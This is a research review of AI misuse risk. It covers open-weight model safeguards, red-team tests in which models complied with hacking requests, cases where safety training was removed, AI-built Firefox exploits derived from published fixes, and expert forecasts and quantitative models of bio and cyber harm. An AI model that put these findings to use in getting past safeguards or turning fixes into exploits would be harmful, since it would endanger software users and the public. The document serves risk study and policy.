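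Other testers met as little resistance from Chinese models. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tests. When researchers at Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 attack a web browser, no refusal, monitoring or other safeguard stopped them at any of the companies that hosted the model.

The evidence on terrorism is more mixed. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, put harmful requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what a search would find. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and another 15% of the time they warned about the danger but still answered. The test included no follow-up questions, so a persistent user would probably have got more help.

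The safest models in this benchmark were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, with China's MiniMax close behind. So a developer can release an open-weight model that refuses about as well as a closed one, at least on the day of release. The benchmark included only four closed models, too few for a general comparison of open and closed models. After an open-weight model is released, other people can deliberately remove its safety training. Two of the models tested had been altered this way, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

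Safeguards on open-weight models are less durable because most of a closed model's protection sits outside the model. The developer filters inputs and outputs, monitors accounts and bans users, all of which requires control over access. Once someone downloads the weights, the only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse, and AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse it. The developer also cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. When SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra complied with requests it should have refused, OpenAI replaced that version before release. If OpenAI had already published the weights, the faulty copies would have stayed in circulation.

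### What defenders can do with a head start

Restricted release is meant to give defenders time, and they have used some of it. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The Hacker News (2026) reports that work with GPT-5.6-Cyber uncovered over 400 flaws that could give an intruder greater control of a machine, all in the core of one popular operating system.

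Finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maker has written a fix and users have installed it. The published fix can help attackers, because it shows where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) measured how quickly an attacker could use that information. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only information available to outsiders at the time, including the fixes that Mozilla had published for the Firefox browser but not yet sent to users.

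GLM-5.3 built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each took between 12 and 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing. But the researchers spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, mostly to build and test a realistic set-up, so a first attempt would cost an attacker more than $1,000. They also spent around $100,000 trying to attack Google's Chrome browser and failed. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it.

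Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If a fix waits a full week for the next update, an attacker who needs 48 hours to turn the fix into an exploit has five days to use it before the update comes out, and longer against people who delay installing the update.

This weakens the case for relying on a head start. Suppose defenders find a flaw in April with a model that attackers can match only in late September. While the flaw stays secret, the software's maker has more than five months to prepare a fix. Once the maker publishes the fix, attackers can work backwards from it to the flaw in a day or two. A hospital that installs updates every 90 days could then have a known hole in its systems for about 88 days, however early the defenders found it. Ament and colleagues recommend that makers keep fixes private until they are ready to send them out. That is harder for open-source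 projects, where anyone can read the code as it changes. It may not work for long elsewhere either, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos can identify fixes in finished Windows programs.

### Weaknesses in encryption

Some flaws are much harder to repair than a browser bug. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

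According to an official US warning quoted by Alexander Martin, later findings did affect some systems in use, and this time the companies withheld the details. On 5 December, they said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks, but they announced no pause in the research. Three days later, Martin also reports, Anthropic announced that no customer could use Claude for research into defeating encryption, a ban that includes academic cryptographers.

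Keeping a finding secret differs from restricting a model because anyone with enough mathematics can use a known weakness in a cipher without AI, so a single leak would end the protection. Other researchers also learn from the statement that there is something to find, and they may soon have open-weight models good enough to look for it. Replacing a cipher means changing every device and program that relies on it, including old equipment that nobody maintains. That usually takes years, so a secret that lasts four to seven months covers only the beginning of the work.

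### Slower repairs in biology

Quick fixes are even rarer in biology than in software. Mozilla can send one update to Firefox's 200 million users, but nobody can update human immune systems that way. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus behind COVID-19 in January 2020, and a regulator first approved a fully tested vaccine that December. That was extraordinarily fast, yet most of the world's population still had to wait for doses. Companies that sell DNA can update their checks on orders within days, but this helps only when an attacker orders from a company that checks. Giving biologists a dangerous model some months early would therefore help less than giving it to software makers, so keeping it from attackers matters more in biology.

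The delay in biology is also harder to measure. AISI warns against applying its hacking estimate to other abilities. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes a test that OpenAI ran before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the leading Chinese open-weight models did about as well. This might mean there was hardly any delay, but it might equally mean that the questions no longer separated good models, which has since become a common problem with such tests. A comparison on design tasks, which the best models still fail, would be more informative.

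### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

One argument for defence is that a software maker who fixes a flaw protects every user who installs the fix, while attackers have to find another flaw. Makers also have their own source code and, since April, earlier access to the best models. Criminals need several things besides an exploit. In the autumn, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview's weights in April, because GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and little had visibly changed.

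A rush of critical flaws in widely used software, which people in the industry named Black October, then strained the specialists who respond to break-ins. Lambert still largely holds the earlier view but is now nervous about it. The rush is ambiguous evidence, because the maker of the software can fix a disclosed flaw, but attackers can also read about it. A count of disclosures doesn't show whether fixes or attacks reached most machines first.

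Those who expect attackers to gain more point out, as Zhang does, that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to close them all. That advantage is limited, because a break-in takes many steps and the defender may need to notice only one of them. Zhang's stronger point is that attackers can tolerate less reliable tools. A defender can't safely hand a hospital's network to a tool that sometimes breaks things, but an attacker whose tool fails can try again. In an early poll that Zhang cites, experts leaned towards expecting attackers to gain more, at least in the short term. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents also favoured attackers, arguing that old systems and human error will remain easy targets however good defensive tools become.

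The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they tend to have different software in mind. A browser or cloud service that updates itself within days probably becomes safer when attackers and defenders both get better models, particularly if its maker gets them first. A water company with 15-year-old control equipment becomes less safe, since attackers can use the new models at once and the company may have no update to install. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed an open letter about such organisations, which have only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). For the next year or two, attackers will probably gain more overall, because so much of the equipment people depend on is like the water company's.

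Over a longer period, the answer depends on how many flaws are left. If most important programs contain a few dozen serious ones, defenders with good models could find nearly all of them, and attackers with the same models would find almost none. If there are thousands, or if programmers using AI add new ones as fast as others remove them, 10,000 fixes make little difference to an attacker who needs only one flaw. Researchers could find out which is true by running an open-weight model on software that Glasswing's members have already searched. If the members had already reported most of the flaws it finds, few are left.

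A Lawfare article argues that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is an "unwinnable battle" and that governments should work on securing their systems instead. Events in 2026 support the advice about securing systems more than the claim that the battle cannot be won. Restrictions on Mythos Preview did not last, but they held against most attackers for about five months, and a company that installs updates promptly could do a great deal to secure its systems in that time.

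## What experts and forecasters predicted, and how they have scored

People trying to secure their systems need to know how much time they have, but tests, trials and records of attacks cover only existing models. Researchers therefore also ask people to predict what later models will do. Several of those predictions can now be checked. Models passed a hard virology test years earlier than forecasters expected, but chatbots took longer than they expected to help novices in the laboratory.

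### Forecasts of an epidemic

The largest survey of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). It surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Between December 2024 and February 2025, they estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again for thirteen hypothetical test results, assuming models achieved them in early 2026.

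The table gives some of the median answers. The superforecasters' figures and the last row come from *AI and Biological Risk*, an October 2025 blog post that draws on the survey.

| What respondents had to assume | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% | 0.38% |
| Models match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a certain live virus | 1.25% | – |
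| The same, with safeguards on models and checks on DNA orders | 0.4% | – |
| AI enables a tenth of non-experts to make the virus, writes plausible attack plans and helps people obtain sensitive DNA | 2.3% | 3% |

Assuming a high score on the virology test multiplied the experts' estimate by five but the superforecasters' by less than two. The two groups agreed much more closely when the assumption was about what novices could do in practice, as in the last row, where both estimates rose about eightfold. Superforecasters evidently thought a high test score was weak evidence of harm.

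Experts thought safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). They had to assume that frontier models have closed weights and resist attempts to get round their refusals, and that major economies require DNA suppliers to check customers and orders. If an open-weight model ever gave novices this much help with biology, most of the protection would have to come from the checks on DNA orders, and the 0.4% estimate would no longer apply.

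Most experts expected models to reach these abilities between 2030 and 2040. OpenAI's o3 matched the best team of virologists by April 2025, about two months after the survey ended. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks that by then models had probably also met a second condition, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats. OpenAI must have been working on o3 during the survey, so respondents misjudged what developers could already nearly do as well as how fast models would improve.

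### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

In the second survey, the same institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of Active Site's trial, which would arrive within months. Respondents estimated what share of novices would complete all three core tasks, with and without AI (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

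| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.00 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.33 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.25 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

The overall median forecast for the AI group was 21.8 points too high. Respondents overrated novices in general, which accounts for 5.4 points of the error. They also expected AI to add 15 points, but the AI group did slightly worse than the group without it, which accounts for the other 16.4.

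Superforecasters came closest on both success rates. They also predicted the smallest gain in percentage points, while virologists predicted the smallest proportional gain. The virologists greatly overestimated how many untrained participants would manage the work with only the internet, predicting nearly a third, perhaps because people who do such work every day forget how long it took them to learn it.

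None of the differences between groups was statistically significant at the 5% level. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly redrew the sample at random, the order of the three groups stayed the same more than 75% of the time. This is some evidence that a forecasting record helps more than knowledge of the field, but it comes from a single trial.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the result. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. The 2026 figure is probably too low, because they answered long before the reanalysis that found newer models better at planning. If better plans only doubled the AI group's successes, from four to eight, the rate would be about 10%.

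A repeat of the trial may not settle the matter. If the true success rate with 2026 models is 7%, a group of 77 would usually have between two and ten successes (3% to 13%), so the result could easily match the forecast for 2030 instead. Half of the respondents gave a central estimate between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one participant, which is much closer agreement than any trial of this size could confirm.

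Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3% before the trial's result and 0.2% after. Of the 65 people, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. Among the 15 respondents who had predicted the trial best (ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists), the estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

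In the first round, respondents' median estimate of outbreak risk rose with the hypothetical trial result, from 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded to 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. Respondents had to assume that 5% would succeed without AI, so a 25% success rate is a fivefold uplift, and it roughly doubles the estimated risk.

A straight line fits these answers well, with a risk of 0.2% if no novice succeeds and an increase of 0.02 percentage points for each percentage point in the novices' success rate. It makes sense that some risk would remain without novices, because the survey counted laboratory accidents as human-caused and trained attackers don't need help meant for novices. The risk from novices rises fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5%, but the total risk rises by a much smaller proportion.

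### Too late for the test, too early for the laboratory

Both errors involve o3. It matched the best virologists years earlier than forecast, and a few months later it was among the models that failed to give Active Site's novices a clear advantage.

Both mistakes could come from assuming that a model can't beat virologists on a test until it can guide a novice through laboratory work. Forecasters who assumed this would expect the test result late, because guiding a novice is hard, and would expect novices to start succeeding once a model passed. This is only a guess about how they reasoned, since the surveys had different respondents, but it also fits the superforecasters, who reacted least to the imagined test score and later overestimated the AI group's success the least.

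Models met the condition for the 1.5% forecast almost a year before the date in the question, so the experts' answer, taken literally, implies that the risk for 2028 is now 1.5% a year. Yet Parry and colleagues' respondents, who answered months after o3's result, put it at 0.3%. The two panels had different members, which explains some of the difference. A more likely reason is that experts who imagined a model beating virologists by early 2026 also imagined AI that was much stronger in every other way, and o3 wasn't. A conditional forecast includes the risk from everything the respondent associates with the condition, not just the risk that the condition adds by itself.

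Correcting for both errors would move the predicted dates for test scores earlier and those for help in the laboratory later. The second correction applies much less to hacking, because an AI agent can carry out an attack itself.

### Four dates for biological weapons

*AI and Biological Risk* gives median dates for four kinds of help with biological weapons. The post separates help with existing weapons, which takes no advanced research, from help in developing new ones.

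| Median date | Who gets the help | Weapons | Developer's threshold | As of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by October 2025 | Experts | Existing | None | Plausible for planning, unproven for the rest |
| Late 2025 | Novices | Existing | OpenAI's High | Developers couldn't rule it out, and nobody has shown it |
| Late 2026 | Experts | New | OpenAI's Critical | OpenAI's rating is still High |
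| Early 2028 | Novices | New | None | Not yet due |

The first date was a judgement about the present. It was based on three signs, all of which arguably held: models outperform most virologists at troubleshooting, biologists use AI routinely, and developers report that their models can help experts. OpenAI, for example, had stated that o3 and o4-mini could help experts "with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat". But planning is only part of acquiring and using a weapon, and the published trials with experts have all been paper exercises.

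The late-2025 date for novices rested largely on developers' warnings. In April 2025 OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of giving such help. Anthropic had run a planning exercise in which participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without AI, and it had set the threshold for serious concern at five times as high. That threshold is hard to interpret because the group without AI averaged 25%, and five times that is 125%.

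Evidence from that winter left the question open. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites the December 2025 RAND paper by Brent and McKelvey as finding that current models can guide users through the technical processes involved. The finding doesn't contradict the Active Site trial, since novices can receive correct guidance and still fail to carry it out.

The post said the question would be settled if AI enabled a tenth of non-experts to make a certain virus, but nobody has run that experiment. It would need a comparison group, because 12% of the people without AI in the Active Site trial produced a different, harmless virus. On the available evidence, late 2025 was too early for a typical novice, but no study shows whether it was also too early for an unusually talented one.

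Even questions about what developers would announce were hard to judge. The post reports that forecasting platforms gave a 65% chance that OpenAI would report a model at High or above by the end of 2025, and a 37% chance that Anthropic would announce a model at the safety level it used for help to novices. By the time of the post, OpenAI had been treating a model as High for three months, and Anthropic had switched on the stronger safeguards five months earlier. The odds presumably stayed so low because a developer can treat a model as dangerous without reporting that it is.

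The late-2026 date is the most instructive because its reasoning can be checked separately from its conclusion. Few tests measured how much models help experts, so the post used METR's time horizons for software instead. It assumed that a model able to complete eight-hour tasks fairly reliably could also help experts with new biological research. It forecast that the 50% horizon would reach eight hours around April 2026. It assumed the 80% horizon was a quarter as long, and forecast that it would reach eight hours around December.

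The software forecast was almost exactly right. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February, so the first milestone came about two months early. METR's November figure was a 50% horizon of 27 hours, which the post's ratio converts to an 80% horizon of about 6.8 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in mid-December.

The conclusion about biology hasn't followed. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in November, and experts in pandemic science found it weak at producing new ideas for threats. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described engineering a new pathogen as still requiring rare expertise, specialised equipment and years of failed experiments, all of which AI speeds up. But Anthropic is no longer certain that its models fall short. One of the post's two signs, credible reports of AI-assisted biological discoveries, has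 arguably appeared too, since OpenAI's models have designed proteins that work in the laboratory.

The date could still be right, and the remaining weeks of 2026 probably won't settle it. Anthropic has also rewritten the threshold that the post used as a definition, so a future announcement from the company may be about something other than what the post predicted. In this case, a correct forecast of software ability gave little guidance on when models would be able to help with new weapons.

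The early-2028 date depends on an even looser link. Its author imagined an expert virologist guiding a few biology graduates through original research by phone, email and video calls, and thought an AI that could do the same would be close to matching humans in general intelligence. The author's median date for that was 2028, but the author was too uncertain to see any point in naming a month. Researchers could test this scenario safely by having a model coach novices through a new, harmless experiment.

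### The expert panel of June 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

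Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, had a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031 and an even chance of coming by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an overall chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. These figures are rough because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the experts' individual products.

Much of this risk does not come from misuse. Respondents most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower, alongside transport accidents. Their forecast for an event caused by attackers would therefore be at most 16%, and probably well below that.

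Experts on the panel predicted the cybercrime losses that people would report to the FBI under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
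| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

By 2031, losses would be 52% higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Reported losses for 2025 were nearly $21 billion, so the slow case implies growth of about 14% a year and the rapid case about 22%. Both are below the recent rate of about 27% a year, at which losses roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. Six more years at that rate would bring them to $87 billion.

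The median expert expected cybercrime losses to grow more slowly than before, even in a world where AI outdoes the best humans. Slower growth is plausible, since a boom in investment fraud can't continue forever and defenders will use AI too. But $70 billion looks low for such a world. The experts gave a one-in-four chance to losses of $93 billion or more, and $93 billion is roughly what the recent trend would produce without any added effect from AI.

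The first of these forecasts can be scored in 2027, when the FBI totals its reports for 2026. Scoring it will be awkward because the scenarios describe AI in 2030. A total of $31 billion would mean either that progress is rapid and the experts were right, or that progress is slow and they guessed too low. The 2030 scenario also changed the forecasts for 2026 by $6 billion, which is odd because the year was nearly half over. Respondents must have taken the scenario as information about the path AI was already on.

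AI's share of the total will stay uncertain even then. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* argues that working out that share will take several kinds of evidence.

The panel was also asked whether the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030, and experts gave 25% by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the US government cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count, because Anthropic had already released them. Readers who care whether governments will step in would think the forecasters expected action too late, but under the question's wording the forecasts haven't yet been wrong.

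### Nine predictions about a first attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work backwards to the causes. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may happen. Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, reports the paper's warning that companies must act now.

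Predictions about how an attack will happen are useful because they identify decisions that someone could change today. A developer who knows only that the annual risk is 0.3% doesn't know which safeguard to fix.

The nine predictions about the first attack are harder to score, however. Nobody can check them until an attack happens, so years without one are no evidence for or against any of them. When an attack does come, all nine will be judged on that one event. If they share an assumption, such as the kind of model the attackers use, they could all be right or all be wrong together, so nine correct answers would count for much less than successes on nine separate events. Investigators would also have to agree that the attack was "AI-enabled", which can be unclear, as the Delhi bombing shows.

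### How far to trust forecasts of rare events

At an annual risk of 0.3%, people would cause a large epidemic about once in 330 years, and at 1.5%, about once in 67 years. One such epidemic would multiply by five the odds that the higher estimate is right rather than the lower one. Each year without one would lower those odds by only about 1%, so it would take about 130 such years to cut them to a fifth. Nobody will know by 2030 which estimate was better unless such an epidemic happens.

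Parry and colleagues got round this by also asking about events whose outcomes could be checked, then comparing the outbreak estimates of those who predicted these events best with the whole group's. The method assumes that someone good at forecasting an eight-week trial is also good at forecasting a once-in-centuries disaster, which nobody has shown. Even if that is true, it does little to narrow the estimates here. The best forecasters initially gave 0.18% and the whole group gave 0.3%, a small difference compared with the 200-fold range between the quarter of respondents who gave 0.005% or less and the quarter who gave 1% or more.

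Experts and superforecasters have also given different estimates. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing over 1% of humanity by 2030 at 1.22%, while superforecasters put it at 0.25%, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). For 2050 the figures were 8% and 1.5%. A government's cost-benefit analysis would value a safeguard against such a pathogen about five times as highly if it used the experts' estimates. In the 2025 survey the two groups' baseline estimates were nearly equal, but that question concerned a much smaller epidemic.

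How researchers question experts and average their answers can matter just as much. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers. They put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks above 10%, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. They put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities in general at 21.5% without new precautions.

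Catastrophe here meant, for example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The institute's June panel saw only about a 16% chance by 2031 of an event that could involve as few as 50 deaths. AI can't be more likely to cause a million deaths than to cause at least 50, so the panels either disagree sharply or answered different questions.

Saeri and colleagues also counted intangible harms, such as the collapse of democratic norms. They report means, which a few high answers can raise a great deal. If nine people answer 1% and one answers 50%, the median is 1% but the mean is 5.9%. Their experts divided probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A respondent with no firm view who spread it evenly would give catastrophe 20% without having any particular disaster in mind. The researchers describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

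Forecasts are also limited to the risks somebody thought to ask about. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the central limit on current risk analysis and attributes it to the habit of inferring future dangers only from past ones. It proposes that analysts first generate and refine catastrophic scenarios systematically, then estimate the likelihood and harm of each.

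Elicited forecasts are more useful for comparing risks than for estimating their absolute size. A respondent who puts every probability ten times too high can still be right that one safeguard removes most of the added risk and another removes little. Different methods also agree more closely than the 200-fold range suggests. Assuming half of novices could do the laboratory work, the median risk was 1.25% in the first survey and 1.3% in the second. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a structured model and estimates 1.0% for a lone attacker under a milder assumption. This agreement is only modest support for the estimates, because the respondents have read much of the same research and the model also draws on expert opinion.

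Active Site's planned repeat is a chance to improve on this with little extra work. Before it starts, the same respondents could predict the results for chatbots and agents separately, and state how each possible outcome would change their estimated risk of an outbreak. Comparing those statements with their revised estimates would show whether conditional forecasts predict even how the forecasters themselves change their minds. The puzzle over the 1.5% gives some reason to doubt that they do.

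## Models that turn capability into expected harm

A forecaster who gives one number for the risk of an attack may not know which beliefs produced it. Risk models split the number into parts that people can estimate, and argue about, one at a time. Most models of AI misuse use some version of this formula:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts by each × chance of success × damage per success

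Expected harm is an average over everything that could happen in a year. The actual harm from a common crime such as online extortion is fairly close to that average in most years. But if an epidemic has a 1% chance of happening each year, it causes no harm in 99 years out of 100 and a disaster in the other, so the harm in any actual year is far from the average.

### How small gains multiply

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year. AI then attracts 50 more groups, lets each group make 13 attempts a year and raises the success rate to 7%, while the damage per success stays the same. The expected harm is multiplied by 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.4, or about 2.7, and rises to about $27 million a year.

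No single factor grew by more than half. An uplift trial would have found only the 1.4-fold increase in success rates, because it can't show how many more people would attack. If safeguards kept four fifths of attackers from getting any help, and the rest gained as before, harm would rise by only about 35%.

### The hardest step

Harm need not rise in line with test scores, because an attack usually fails if any necessary step fails. Suppose an attack has five such steps, and the attacker has a 90% chance at four of them and a 10% chance at the fifth. The whole attack succeeds 6.6% of the time (0.9⁴ × 0.1). A model could improve those odds in two ways:

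| | Each easy step | Hard step | Average over the steps | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 10% | 74% | 6.6% |
| Easy steps perfected | 100% | 10% | 82% | 10% |
| Hard step improved | 90% | 50% | 82% | 33% |

Both improvements raise the average of the five scores from 74% to 82%, but the first makes the attack one and a half times as likely to succeed, and the second makes it five times as likely.

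Serious uplift can therefore arrive suddenly. Developers could spend years perfecting the easy steps with little effect on attacks, then release a model that raises the chance of success on the hard step from 10% to 50%, and with it the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Exploit writing changed about this abruptly in 2026. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, announced two months later, produced 181 working exploits from the same flaws.

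To predict when such a jump will happen, a forecaster has to know which step is hardest and how long it would take a skilled person. If it would take four times as long as the forecaster assumes, the predicted date will be too early by two doublings of the time horizon, which is about seven months at the recent rate and 14 months at the older one.

The hardest step also differs between attackers. A model that guarantees success at the easy steps adds only 3 percentage points to the overall chance of success for a group that usually fails at the hard step, but 34 points for a group with a specialist who never fails at it.

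### Nine models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has applied the formula to nine kinds of cyberattack, from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits each attack into steps using the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue and keeps only the steps whose failure would stop the attack. It estimates the chance of success at each step, given success at the previous one, then multiplies these chances together.

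Linking these chances to test scores took more judgement. Murray and colleagues chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two public hacking benchmarks. They asked experts to imagine a model that could do every task up to a given one, and to estimate each factor for attackers who had that model. For a single attack scenario, each expert made 50 estimates, then made them again after a discussion.

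Only nine of the 43 experts invited took part, and they covered one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates while playing five different security experts. A computer then drew a value for each factor from the estimated ranges, multiplied the values and repeated this many times. This produces a range for total harm instead of a single figure, as SaferAI's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains.

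Without AI, the ransomware scenario has ten criminal groups that each attack 200 firms a year. Of these attacks, 6.4% succeed, and each success does about $0.8 million of damage, for a total of $102 million a year. The table shows how the simulated experts estimate three of the inputs would change with AI, giving the most likely value and, where available, a 90% range.

| Input | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that passes every benchmark task |
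|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Success at moving between machines | 65% (50% to 80%) | 70% (45% to 86%) | 71% (46% to 89%) |
| Recovery cost per victim | $0.65m ($0.3m to $1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m to $1.8m) | $0.76m ($0.38m to $1.5m) |

The ranges are much wider than the differences between the columns. Going from 2025's best AI to a perfect benchmark score raises the estimate by about six criminal groups, but the high end of the range for 2025's AI is 15 times the low end.

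Expected harm rose with 2025's best AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, probably in part because of how Claude made the estimates. Claude predicted that AI tools would hinder these attackers, and it gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which lowers the average when the original range has a long upper tail. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across scenarios, and AI didn't consistently help either skilled or unskilled attackers more.

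In the one scenario both groups estimated, the human experts expected much larger increases in harm than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups' estimates of the probability of success differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Most of the disagreement was therefore about the number of attackers, how often they would attack and how much damage they would do, none of which hacking tests measure.

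To save the experts' time, Murray and colleagues didn't ask how AI would change steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time, which lowers their estimates. In the ransomware scenario, three steps each succeed about 90% of the time, and perfecting all three would raise the overall success rate by 37%. Murray and colleagues also assume that every attacker has full access to the AI and that defenders don't respond, which raises the estimates. They call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

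### A $10 billion worm

Halstead and Righetti, researchers at the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), studied worms in more depth than other kinds of attack. Worms are programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, and the study focused on those that destroy or lock data. They estimate that the two worst, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively in 2017.

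Both worms relied on exploits that were stolen from the US National Security Agency, leaked that April, and put to use within two months. Halstead and Righetti conclude that writing such exploits is the hardest step. The leak is the nearest thing to a real test of the five-step example, because attackers who got the exploits from someone else could evidently manage the other steps.

Their model has five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they multiply the chance that its members could launch a worm by the chance that at least one would want to, which gives a yearly probability *pᵢ*. The chance that at least one class attacks is

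P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅)

and multiplying this by the damage gives the expected harm. The model includes only the first major attack of the year, because that attack could either prompt better defences or inspire imitators.

In mid-2025, eight cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters estimated how the risk would change if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers write such exploits with three months' work. They had to assume that the model had open weights and no safeguards. They roughly estimated that there were 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers, so a quarter would be 2,500 to 25,000 people.

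| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage | about 12%, rising to 41% | about 5%, rising to 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms | $15 billion, rising to $67 billion | $10 billion, rising to $33 billion |

Experts estimate that AI raises the chance of a $10 billion attack 3.5-fold, and superforecasters estimate threefold. Their estimates of annual damage without AI are harder to believe, because both are more than ten times the historical average. Two worms did at least $1 billion of damage between 2009 and 2025, an average of under $1 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti find the estimates without AI implausible and put more trust in their own model, which implies an increase in expected damage of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

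Halstead and Righetti's model depends heavily on the damage a worm could do, which they put at $1 billion to $150 billion. An accidental off switch stopped the WannaCry worm after seven hours. Extending its early growth by 13 hours, assuming no machines were protected, gives $3.9 trillion of damage. They reject that figure because defenders would react and because a company that has already shut down loses little more when further machines fail. They took their upper limit from an insurer's scenarios instead.

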